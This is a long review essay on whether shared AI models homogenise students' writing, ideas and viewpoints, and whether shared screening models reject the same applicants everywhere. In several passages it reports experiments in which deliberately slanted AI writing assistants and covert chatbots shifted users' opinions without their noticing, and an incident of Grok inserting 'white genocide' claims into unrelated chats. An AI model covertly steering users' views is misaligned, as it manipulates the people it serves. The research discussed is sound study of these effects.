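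These figures show how spread out the scores were, not how similar the essays were. After GPT-5-mini revised them, essays from the least cohesive third averaged 4.07 out of 5 for cohesion and those from the most cohesive third averaged 4.12. But two essays can both score 4 for cohesion while taking opposite positions on abolishing the Electoral College. The change in structure is more worrying. The 34 essays with the most original structures dropped from an average of 2.86 to 2.05, though a little of that drop may have come from selecting the essays with the highest initial scores.

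In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI and opened a ChatGPT account on those students' computers.

Essays by students with access to AI were not significantly more alike than essays by students without it. The average similarity between essays on the same question was 0.788 in the group without AI and 0.003 higher in the group with it. Students with AI also scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took immediately afterwards without help. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, though that estimate is less certain (p = 0.068).

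### Why the answers differ

The most important difference is probably how much of the writing the AI did. In Inoshita and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini rewrote every essay. At Middlebury, about 70% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so, most often to have a concept explained, and only 29% of those with access asked it to draft text.

Average similarity changes little when only a minority of students draft with AI. If 29% do, both students have drafted with AI in only about 8% of pairs (0.29 × 0.29). If the essays in those pairs were 0.10 more similar than usual and all other pairs were unchanged, the group's average would rise by about 0.008, which would be hard to detect with around 18 essays on each question in each group. The Middlebury result is good evidence that giving a class access to ChatGPT needn't make its essays noticeably more alike, but it is much weaker evidence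 about the essays that ChatGPT drafted.

The two studies also measured different things. An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, so it could miss a change in how well paragraphs connect. Essays on the same Middlebury question had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for essays on the same topic but a different question, so even a change of question moved the score by only 0.07. Inoshita and colleagues' scores could detect a change in cohesion but not whether two students had made the same argument. The studies might have found the same results if each had used both measures.

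The task may also help explain why earlier experiments found more convergence. The Middlebury students all had the same introductory reading, and their essays already resembled it closely without AI, which may have left less room for ChatGPT to make them more alike. Contractor and Reyes instead suggest that brainstorming leads people towards common AI suggestions, while their own essay questions allowed many valid responses. Their explanation isn't very convincing, since a short story allows more valid responses than an essay on the barriers to carbon capture.

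The choice of AI tool explains little of the result, because nearly all the Middlebury students who used AI chose ChatGPT, although they could use any tool. The sample could explain more. The students attended a selective college where most students had used AI before, and their average grade was 3.68 out of 4. Proctors also watched them work. Younger or less confident students doing homework alone might let AI do more of the writing.

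### How students use AI when nobody is watching

Students who use ChatGPT for an essay may use it in very different ways. *NIRVANA* (2026), a collection of recorded writing sessions, includes a session in which one student wrote almost everything and asked ChatGPT only to shorten a sentence. Another student copied most of the question into ChatGPT, asked for one revision and pasted in the result. A yes-or-no survey question about AI use would put both students in the same group.

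The best evidence on heavy use comes from applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025 through GPTZero, an AI-writing detector. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mainly by AI, although the programme had banned it. The rate was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

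Detectors have a poor record with people writing in a second language, as the seven detectors from 2023 showed. But the detector Isley and colleagues used flagged almost nothing from the years before ChatGPT, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. If anything, their figures are too low, because they left out essays that mixed human and AI writing.

Each application had five essays, so the share of essays written by AI was below 56%. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.3 AI-written essays. If that average held in 2025, AI wrote about a quarter of all essays. In the Middlebury experiment, a different detector classed a similar share, about 29%, of the text from students with AI access as AI-generated. The light supervision in that experiment may therefore have reduced AI writing less than one might expect.

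Isley and colleagues measured the essays' quality and the applicants' chances of admission, but not how similar the essays were. In one of their tests, admissions officers did better than chance at telling AI essays from human ones, so the AI essays probably had some features in common. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were written by AI. An applicant who uses AI to polish an essay may end up sounding like other applicants who did the same.

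Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reported that the language in essays submitted to one selective college had become more alike since 2022. Admissions essays differ from most schoolwork, though, because applicants are writing about themselves and have a strong reason to polish every sentence.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

*Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) measured 67 features of grammar and style, such as word length and pronoun use, in 1,619 reports from an introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University. Reports from 2024 and 2025 were closer to the style of language models than reports from 2021 and 2022, especially in the first and last fifths of each report.

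The students' style had also moved closer to that of published statisticians, so part of the change may be an improvement, or at least what a statistics lecturer would want. Two students who both sound more like ChatGPT can still choose different variables for their models and reach different conclusions.

Particular words are an even weaker guide, because students can avoid them and still all make the same argument. Colando and colleagues describe a British study by Mak and Walasek of 4,820 psychology reports. Eight words associated with ChatGPT, including "delve" and "crucial", became much more common between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025, possibly because students had learned to avoid them.

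Style can also converge for reasons that have little to do with AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,262 papers from a large conference on how people use computers. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had returned to their usual level by 2026. Vocabulary became more varied over the same period. These writers were researchers rather than students, but the findings are a reason not to blame ChatGPT for every change after 2022.

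Idea diversity, or how much claims and themes differ from person to person within a group, is harder to measure. Ideally, people who didn't know which students had used AI would list the claims in each essay, and researchers would count how often each claim appeared. Reading thousands of essays is expensive, so most studies rely on embeddings, which reflect topic and phrasing as well as ideas.

The evidence that ideas converge is strongest for stories, brainstorming and personal statements, and limited for ordinary coursework. Colando and colleagues also describe a study by Leppänen and colleagues of essays from 3,582 people on a free online course in AI ethics. After ChatGPT's release, participants' answers to the same question covered different topics than before. This suggests that AI influenced their ideas, but it doesn't show that those ideas became more alike, because topics can change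 without becoming fewer.

### Does the similarity remain without AI?

A student who submits an AI's ideas may still have many of her own, so to find out whether AI has changed how she thinks, researchers have to give her a new task without it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran an experiment with 61 university students. For five days, a randomly chosen half used ChatGPT for creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for an everyday object, while the others worked alone. The students with ChatGPT produced more creative answers, but the answers were also more alike. A month after the experiment, all the students listed uses for a sponge without help. The former ChatGPT users were no more creative than the others, according to the paper's text, but their ideas were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.33 for the others. At the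 start of the experiment, the two groups' similarity scores were almost identical, at 0.35 and 0.36.

This result would be troubling if it held up, because the students would have lost the benefit of ChatGPT while their ideas remained alike. But the experiment was small, and the final comparison used a single object. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether the former ChatGPT users' ideas were more original on the last task. Finally, thirty-one students make 465 pairs, but each student appears in 30 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. If the statistical test treated them as independent, it made the result look more certain than it is.

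It is also unclear what the students retained. They might have been thinking of the same uses for a sponge, or have learned from ChatGPT to describe their ideas in a particular way. An embedding could give the same score in both cases, but a person reading the lists could probably tell the difference quickly.

Contractor and Reyes found no lasting similarity. Their students returned after a week and wrote a second essay without AI, on a different question about the same topic. Essays by students who had access to AI for the first essay were again no more alike than the others. Graders rated them slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance.

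The experiments differ too much to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues' students took ideas from ChatGPT every day for five days, while the Middlebury students had one session and mostly asked for explanations. How students used AI seemed to matter for learning as well. The Middlebury students who had AI do the work submitted better essays at first, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. There were too few of these students to tell whether they also thought more alike.

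Neither experiment resembles years of using the same AI tutor at school. A better test would randomly assign some classes to use the same tutor for a whole term and others to work without it. At the end, all pupils would answer open questions on new topics without AI, and people would count the different ideas in each class.

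## Does relying on one model narrow the viewpoints students meet?

AI models usually acknowledge that a disputed question is disputed, but they tend to favour the same sides. The language of the question also affects what they include in their answers. Experiments show that slanted AI help can shift people's opinions, especially when someone else has chosen the topic, as a teacher does. Nobody seems to have measured whether a whole cohort of students ends up with fewer viewpoints.

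### Which positions models omit or favour

An Italian asked who invented the radio will probably say Guglielmo Marconi, and a Russian will probably say Alexander Popov. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputes like this in 12 languages. Only 4.6% of the 75,896 answers presented one claimant as the inventor without naming a rival or acknowledging any doubt, but the language of the question affected which claimants appeared.

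| Claimant | Invention | Named when the question was in the claimant's language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (Russian) | Radio | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (Chinese) | Printing | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (Portuguese) | Aeroplane | 81% | 66% |
| The Wright brothers (English) | Aeroplane | 99% | 98% |

The wording of the question also affected how often answers gave a single name. When asked who invented something, 11.2% of answers did so, compared with only 3.1% when the question mentioned two rivals. A pupil who already knows of a rival therefore tends to get a fuller answer than one who doesn't.

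In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect on 14 social and political topics. They had 11 models write passages in 16 languages that supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral, then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its supporting and opposing ones. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic differences, and the choice of model for 12%. Switching to another company's tutor would therefore probably change the slant less than translating the question would.

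About 88% of the variation came from differences among prompts on the same topic in the same language, so two classmates who word a question differently may get different slants from one model. The researchers used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the language effect may come from word choice.

An AI judge then compared each model's case for a position with its case against. It rated 14.5% of all pairs as lopsided, and between 25% and 40% of those on gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalance favoured the "for" side 11.5 times as often as the "against" side, and all 11 models leaned the same way. On climate change, for example, "for" meant supporting environmental policies. Other AI judges found fewer lopsided pairs, but on the same topics and in the same direction. A lopsided pair isn't always a fault, because making both cases equally strong would mislead students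 if the evidence favours one side.

*POW* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were left-leaning and liberal by default, and that most wouldn't or couldn't argue for authoritarian positions or for positions that were both economically right-wing and liberal. However, the range of positions that Meta's Llama models would argue for grew steadily from version 2 to version 4.

Changing the language of a prompt doesn't always change a model's answers much. In a test covering five countries, *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) found that translating the prompts barely changed how models scored each country's history, possibly because the models often kept reasoning in English. Models also have less room to choose whom to mention when they give a score than when they write an essay.

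### Does the slant change opinions?

The early evidence comes from research on AI writing assistants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote essays on standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested continuations that always favoured testing. Their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.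 Even the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions shifted towards that position, and reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the second experiment, which covered four topics including the death penalty, warning people about the bias made no difference.

Most people didn't notice the slant in the AI's suggestions. About three-quarters called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) found a similar lack of awareness across 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions. Writers spent much of their effort deciding whether to accept suggestions, yet felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

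Those assistants were biased on purpose, and an ordinary model's effect seems to be smaller. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of a 1919 strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers than readers of Wikipedia's. This difference doesn't establish that Wikipedia is neutral. The effect was also too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately.

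Repeated exposure to a chatbot's arguments may not change people's views much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. That conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

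| Experiment | What the AI did | Change on a five-point scale | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Made biased suggestions during writing | Almost 0.5 | – |
| Shu and colleagues | Supplied default history summaries | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly in one conversation | 0.49 | 0.36 |

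The covert chatbot failed partly because basic income rarely came up, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned. Pupils have less of this protection, because a teacher can set the same topic for everyone. In a side experiment closer to homework, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations.

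Other results suggest that such effects fade gradually. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of the effect of a political conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a fundraising conversation had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. None of these experiments followed pupils who returned to the same tutor throughout a school year.

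### Pressure towards Western norms

A model's defaults can also replace local detail. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. GPT-4o gave some of them suggestions as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

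No Indian participant who wrote without AI chose sushi, but sushi appeared in three of the Indians' AI-assisted essays. Indians who described Diwali without AI often wrote about worship and rituals, while those who used AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

A program trained to tell Indian from American writing was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without AI and 83.5% when they wrote with it. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, which suggests that the change went beyond foods and festivals. Indian writing moved towards American writing more than the reverse, though both effects were small. The evidence on people's choice of subject is weaker. Thirteen of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of the 36 who wrote with it, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

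A vendor may be able to correct some of this with little effort. GPT-4o adapted its suggestions when the text contained Indian context, so the vendor could put local context in a national tutor's standing instructions.

### Does a whole cohort converge?

A slanted tutor can move a cohort without making its members more alike. If every pupil moves half a point to the left, the average changes but the distances between pupils don't. Opinions converge if pupils far from the model's position move towards it more than pupils near it. Suppose each pupil moves a fraction w of the way from her own opinion to the model's:

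new opinion = old opinion + w × (model's position − old opinion)

The spread of opinions then shrinks by the same fraction. If w is 0.1, the standard deviation falls by 10%.

The history experiment doesn't fit this pattern. When Shu and colleagues deliberately gave the summaries a liberal framing, the opinions of liberals, moderates and conservatives all shifted by about the same amount, 0.18 to 0.21 points. Summaries with a conservative framing mainly shifted the opinions of conservatives, which would widen the differences of opinion in a politically mixed class.

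Pupils who still disagree may rely on the same few arguments, and a five-point scale wouldn't detect that. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a possible feedback loop in which people absorb a model's common patterns and reproduce them in their own writing. But the changes they cite in real populations, such as Reddit users and scientists, are mostly stylistic. Moon and colleagues did find a narrower range of ideas, but in personal statements rather than schoolwork.

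To show that a national tutor narrows the range of students' opinions, researchers would need to compare students' views and arguments before and after it was introduced, ideally alongside a similar group without it.

### One history question for a whole country

In 1600, Michael the Brave, the prince of Wallachia, brought Transylvania and Moldavia under his rule. Whether he meant to unite all Romanians is still disputed. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) put the claim that he did, along with 13 others, to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. The Romanian and Hungarian answers differed more on this claim than on most of the others. If every 16-year-old in Romania asked the same tutor about it, students at Hungarian-language schools who asked in Hungarian might therefore get a different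 answer from those who asked in Romanian.

If the tutor gives a single answer, most pupils may get the same one, while those who ask in Hungarian may get the opposite. Some of the variation would also be random. When Cocu and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer four times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75–81% of cases, depending on the language. Pupils therefore won't necessarily all get the same answer, but each pupil would see no sign that another answer exists.

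A survey of positions would give her more to work with. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures for judging one:

coverage = defensible positions the tutor lists / all defensible positions

validity = defensible positions the tutor lists / all positions the tutor lists

Suppose historians defend four explanations of Michael's motives, and the tutor lists two of them plus one that no historian defends. Its coverage is 50% and its validity is 67%. If it gives every student the same list, no student in the country learns the other two explanations from it. The scores depend on who decides which explanations are defensible, and Romanian and Hungarian historians might draw up different lists.

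A neutral model can still fail to show students different viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes how a model can stay neutral by covering neither side, as the tutor would if it told pupils only that Michael's motives are debated.

The tutor could instead ask each pupil for her own argument first. Pupils would then start from what they had learned from different teachers, families and books, so their arguments would probably vary more. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

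A pupil who knows nothing about Wallachia has little to base an argument on, and the tutor's objections can still be slanted. Amayuelas and colleagues found that models hedged more when they argued against a position than for it, so pupils on one side might face weaker challenges. A sensible order might be a short factual reading, then the pupil's own argument, then an overview that shows her what she left out.

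### Who chooses the range?

A developer, a vendor and a ministry can all affect which viewpoints a tutor presents. The developer sets the model's defaults through training and can change its instructions. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A vendor can instruct its tutor to list several positions or to avoid a subject. A ministry can tie the answers to an official curriculum, as Jordan does with Siraj.

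Newsday quoted xAI's promise that its tutoring in El Salvador "adjusts to each student's pace, preferences, and mastery level". It isn't clear who decides what the tutor tells pupils about the country's civil war or President Bukele's policies.

If xAI decides how Grok answers, a foreign company could change what students are told in every classroom that uses Grok by editing its instructions. The Salvadoran ministry, if it had that control instead, could correct errors about the country's history that an American company might miss, but it could also remove criticism of the government. A ministry can do the same with a textbook, but anyone can read a textbook, while a tutor's instructions may be secret.

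Existing tests provide little evidence of how Grok would handle these subjects. Guey and colleagues found that Grok 4.3 was among the models that most often credited a single inventor, in about 11–12% of answers. But some of the differences between models came from answer length, and the 12 languages tested didn't include Spanish.

In the experiment on covert persuasion, users of the slanted chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that companies risk losing customers if they try to manipulate them. This is only partly reassuring for schools, because pupils can't easily leave an AI tutor that their ministry has chosen.

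### The case for a shared tutor

A shared tutor may still offer a pupil more viewpoints than she had before. About 95% of the answers in Guey and colleagues' study named a rival or acknowledged a dispute, while a textbook with one paragraph on the telephone may do neither. Sourati and colleagues note that models can simulate a broader range of perspectives than any one person, though perhaps not as broad a range as a real group has. In *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, Burns, Winthrop and colleagues quote a student who said, "We are not exposed to knowledge like in other countries", and hoped that AI would help them catch up.

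A shared AI tutor can show each pupil more viewpoints and still reduce the number taught across a country. A thousand history teachers might each present two explanations of Michael's motives, but not all the same two, so their pupils together might know six. If one tutor presented the same four to everyone, each pupil would know more explanations, but two of the six would no longer be taught in the country's classrooms.

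Schools also teach some things to everyone on purpose. Pupils can argue usefully about Michael's motives only if they agree on what he did. One of Cocu and colleagues' statements was that the Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania, and the models answered it in nearly the same way in all four languages. A history teacher would want every pupil to learn that the regime was responsible, and a tutor that presented "both sides" would be worse.

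## Does a shared model turn the same people away everywhere?

A shared model does this to some extent in hiring. One vendor's algorithms rejected some job applicants everywhere they applied, and this happened more often than it would have if the decisions had been independent. Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of admissions, scholarships or course placement, which differ from hiring in important ways. Where the number of places is fixed, sharing a model mainly changes who misses out rather than how many.

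### Counting the people whom everyone rejects

Outcome homogenization means that the same people receive the same result, usually a bad one, from many deployers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure it. They count systemic failures, the cases in which every available system fails or rejects the same person. They then divide the observed rate by the rate we would expect if the systems failed independently:

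outcome homogenization = observed rate of systemic failure / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the first system's failure rate, f₂ is the second's, and so on for k systems. Suppose the same 200 students apply to three colleges, and each college rejects half of them. If the colleges decided independently, 25 students would get no offer (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). If 50 students get no offer, the score is 2 (50 / 25). If all three colleges use the same ranking, 100 students get no offer and the score is 4 (100 / 25).

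The score can become very large when there are many systems. If ten such colleges decided independently, only 0.1% of students would be left without an offer, so the score would be about 10 if just 2 of the 200 students had none. The percentage of students without an offer, here 1%, is therefore worth reporting alongside the score.

A high score also doesn't explain why the rejections fall on the same people. Ten colleges that decide independently would all reject an applicant who lacks the basic entry requirements. Hard questions cause the same problem when researchers count AI models' shared mistakes.

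Bommasani and colleagues expected systems built from the same parts to fail the same people. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect, usually more for individuals than for racial groups. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, which surprised them. Outcomes were more alike when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of the shared model than when they retrained the model itself for each task. Two vendors that rent the same model might therefore reject different people if they adapt it differently. The foundation models in these experiments, CLIP and RoBERTa, are much older and simpler than the ones behind today's chatbots.

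### Twenty employers, many models

Kim and colleagues, who compared wrong answers on the leaderboards, also simulated a job market. They had 20 language models score 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In each simulated market, every firm was hiring for the same kind of job and interviewed the applicants its model ranked in the top quarter.

When 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but if the firms had picked applicants independently at random, only 0.3% would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). Exclusion was somewhat higher when all the models came from one company, or when firms used only the latest model from each company.

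Twenty perfect recruiters would also have excluded 75% of the applicants, since they would all have agreed on the best quarter. The 20% therefore doesn't measure how many people the models treated unfairly. Some of those 60 CVs were probably a poor fit for the job.

### Following real applicants from one employer to the next

The best field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant has a unique identifier, so the researchers could follow the same person across employers.

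Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. To build a model for a position, pymetrics compared the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff with that of random people in its database. The models recommended about 58% of applicants. The researchers treated the other 42% as rejected, since a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at anyone the model hadn't recommended.

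Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. Among those who applied to ten, the models rejected 4% from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate would have produced rates of about 3% and 0.02%. These comparisons are rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the researchers' own test used each position's actual rate and clearly ruled out independence.

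Different employers shared 42 of the models, but few people applied to two positions that used the same one. However, pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly because they were tired one evening would have had that result count in every application they made during that time. The reused results may explain the repeated rejections as much as the similarity between the models does.

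For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants whom every firm ignored was close to what we would expect if the firms had decided independently. They suggest that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised screening.

Two problems weaken the comparison. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with no vendor in common would reject some of them repeatedly. People who apply to ten positions may also be unusual, since the average person in the data made only 1.24 applications, and some of those who made ten presumably kept applying because they kept failing.

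The researchers also calculated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. They ran 939 applicants through 495 models, and even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic version, people applied only to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants as their real choices. They needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A determined job seeker might manage 25 applications, but a British student can list only five university courses in the main admissions round.

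### Which groups do the models exclude most?

A vendor's average can hide unequal treatment at particular employers. American regulators look more closely when one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all applications, pymetrics models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above that threshold. When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found that 10.6% of positions fell below the threshold for Black applicants, and that these positions had received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The extent of the problem is uncertain because only about 40% of applicants had stated their race.

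Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (*Monocultural Biases*, 2026) looked for similar differences in language models. They gave ten open-weight models a vacancy and two candidates and asked which candidate to interview. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation year, to signal race, gender and age, and asked again. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose him or her less than half the time. If the models had chosen at random, they would have excluded about 1% of candidates.

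The researchers tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that includes instruction tuning. Exclusion rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. Most of the increase seems to come from the models agreeing more about qualifications. The match between candidate and vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after. When models choose between two people, one must lose, so ten models that agreed perfectly on merit would exclude half of the candidates.

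The researchers gave each group the same qualifications, so merit can't explain the differences between groups. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of candidates who appeared to be over 45 and 14.5% of those who appeared to be under 35. The models also tended to prefer Black and female candidates.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
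| Least excluded group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training makes inequality worse, but this depends on how inequality is measured. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, while the ratio of their exclusion rates fell from nearly three to less than two. The study represented candidates with short lists of jobs, skills and degrees rather than full CVs. A bias against older people would matter little among 17-year-olds applying to college, but it could affect adults who want to return to education.

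### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse choices

A simplified example illustrates the hiring trap that Kleinberg and Raghavan identified. Suppose two colleges each have one scholarship to award. Ana would be worth 10 points to either college, Ben 2 and Cara 1. A ranking is either right (Ana, Ben, Cara) or wrongly puts Ana last (Ben, Cara, Ana). Each college's own ranking is right half the time, independently of the other's. A vendor sells a ranking that is right 70% of the time. A coin toss decides which college chooses first, and the other chooses from the two remaining students. The table gives the average value of the student a college gets.

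| | Other college uses its own ranking | Other college uses the vendor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| College uses its own ranking | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| College uses the vendor's ranking | 6.13 | 4.65 |

Each college does better with the vendor's ranking, whatever the other college does. But if both buy it, they get 4.65 each, compared with 4.88 each if both keep their own. When the colleges use separate rankings, Ana misses out only if both overlook her, which happens 25% of the time. This rises to 30% when both use the vendor's ranking.

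The loss disappears if the vendor's ranking is right more than 75% of the time. But Kleinberg and Raghavan show that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate shared ranking will produce the trap if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. Second, the firm that chooses last must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

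Raghavan has since argued that this danger is limited. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that the original result shows only a modest loss under particular conditions. They also cite later work showing that when firms are free to choose their own rankings, the best possible set of hires is worth at most twice as much as the hires they actually make, and the gap is usually much smaller. A college that notices all its rivals overlooking students like Ana has a good reason to look for them itself.

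### When the number of places is fixed

If 1,000 students apply for 500 places, 500 will miss out, however the colleges choose. Peng and Garg (2023) built a model around this point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*. Each student has a true value that all colleges want to know but can only estimate. Under monoculture, all colleges share one estimate, while under polyculture each college makes its own, with its own random error. Colleges make offers to everyone whose estimate is above a cutoff, and students accept the offer they like best.

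When colleges share an estimate, a student who clears the cutoff at one clears it at all of them, so she goes to her first choice. If each college made its own estimate, her only offer might come from her twelfth choice. Students who get in are therefore better off, on average, under monoculture. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they used real language models to rank job applicants. Applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, on average, when all the firms used the same model.

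The theory assumes that students' preferences are random, so all colleges are equally popular. Real students tend to want the same few colleges, which can't admit them all. Peng and Garg ran simulations with shared preferences and found that successful students still did better under monoculture, though fewer of them got their first choice.

Strong students face a bigger risk under monoculture. If 25 colleges make separate estimates, a strong student can be underrated by several and still get into one, but if they share an estimate, a single bad error gets her rejected by all of them. As the number of colleges grows, separate estimates come close to filling every place with the best students, while the errors of a shared estimate remain. Separate estimates improve in this way only if very large errors are rare. Otherwise a student's highest score may reflect one college's large overestimate,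 and according to Hedden and Raghavan, separate judgements then become no better than a lottery.

Different language models already make correlated errors. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the firms hired the best people when they used the latest models. These models agreed with each other more than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

Separate judgements also give an advantage to people who can afford more applications, since each one is another chance of a lucky score. In the 2021–22 admissions cycle, students who sent 15 or more applications through the Common App, an American admissions service, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school as other applicants. With one shared estimate, extra applications don't improve a student's chance of admission. In the job simulation, when firms chose at random, people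 who made 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as people who made one. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely. A shared model could therefore make admissions fairer to students who can't afford 15 application fees of up to $100 each.

### What carries over to schools

Selective admissions is the school decision most like hiring. A college has a limited number of places and a student can accept only one offer, so Hedden and Raghavan expect a shared algorithm to exclude no more students than separate algorithms would. Scholarships and course placement often lack one or both of these limits.

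| Decision | Is the number of places fixed? | Can one student take several? | Likely effect of sharing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective admissions | Usually | No | The same number miss out, but different students |
| Scholarships | Usually | Sometimes | Some students win several and more win none |
| Course placement | Often not | Not relevant | A pupil whom the model underrates loses her second chance |

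Scholarships are more like film awards, which Hedden and Raghavan use to illustrate the limits of their argument, because every jury can honour the same actor. Suppose 100 pupils apply for 50 places at a summer school and for 50 scholarships. If the two selectors choose independently, about 25 pupils get neither. If both use the same ranking, 50 get neither, although the number of places and scholarships hasn't changed.

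Schools often require a minimum score to place a pupil in a course such as advanced mathematics. If a flaw in the model gives a pupil too low a score, changing schools helps her only if the new school uses a different model. A different model would also give another chance to pupils who aren't ready, and some of them would end up in a class they can't follow.

The number of vendors matters too. Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper quotes the researcher Alex Engler, who counted five to ten prominent vendors of enrolment-management algorithms. American colleges use this software to predict which students will enrol and decide how much financial aid to offer. Engler had not measured the effect, but he thought the vendors' methods were similar enough to risk consistently poor results for students who don't fit colleges' past patterns.

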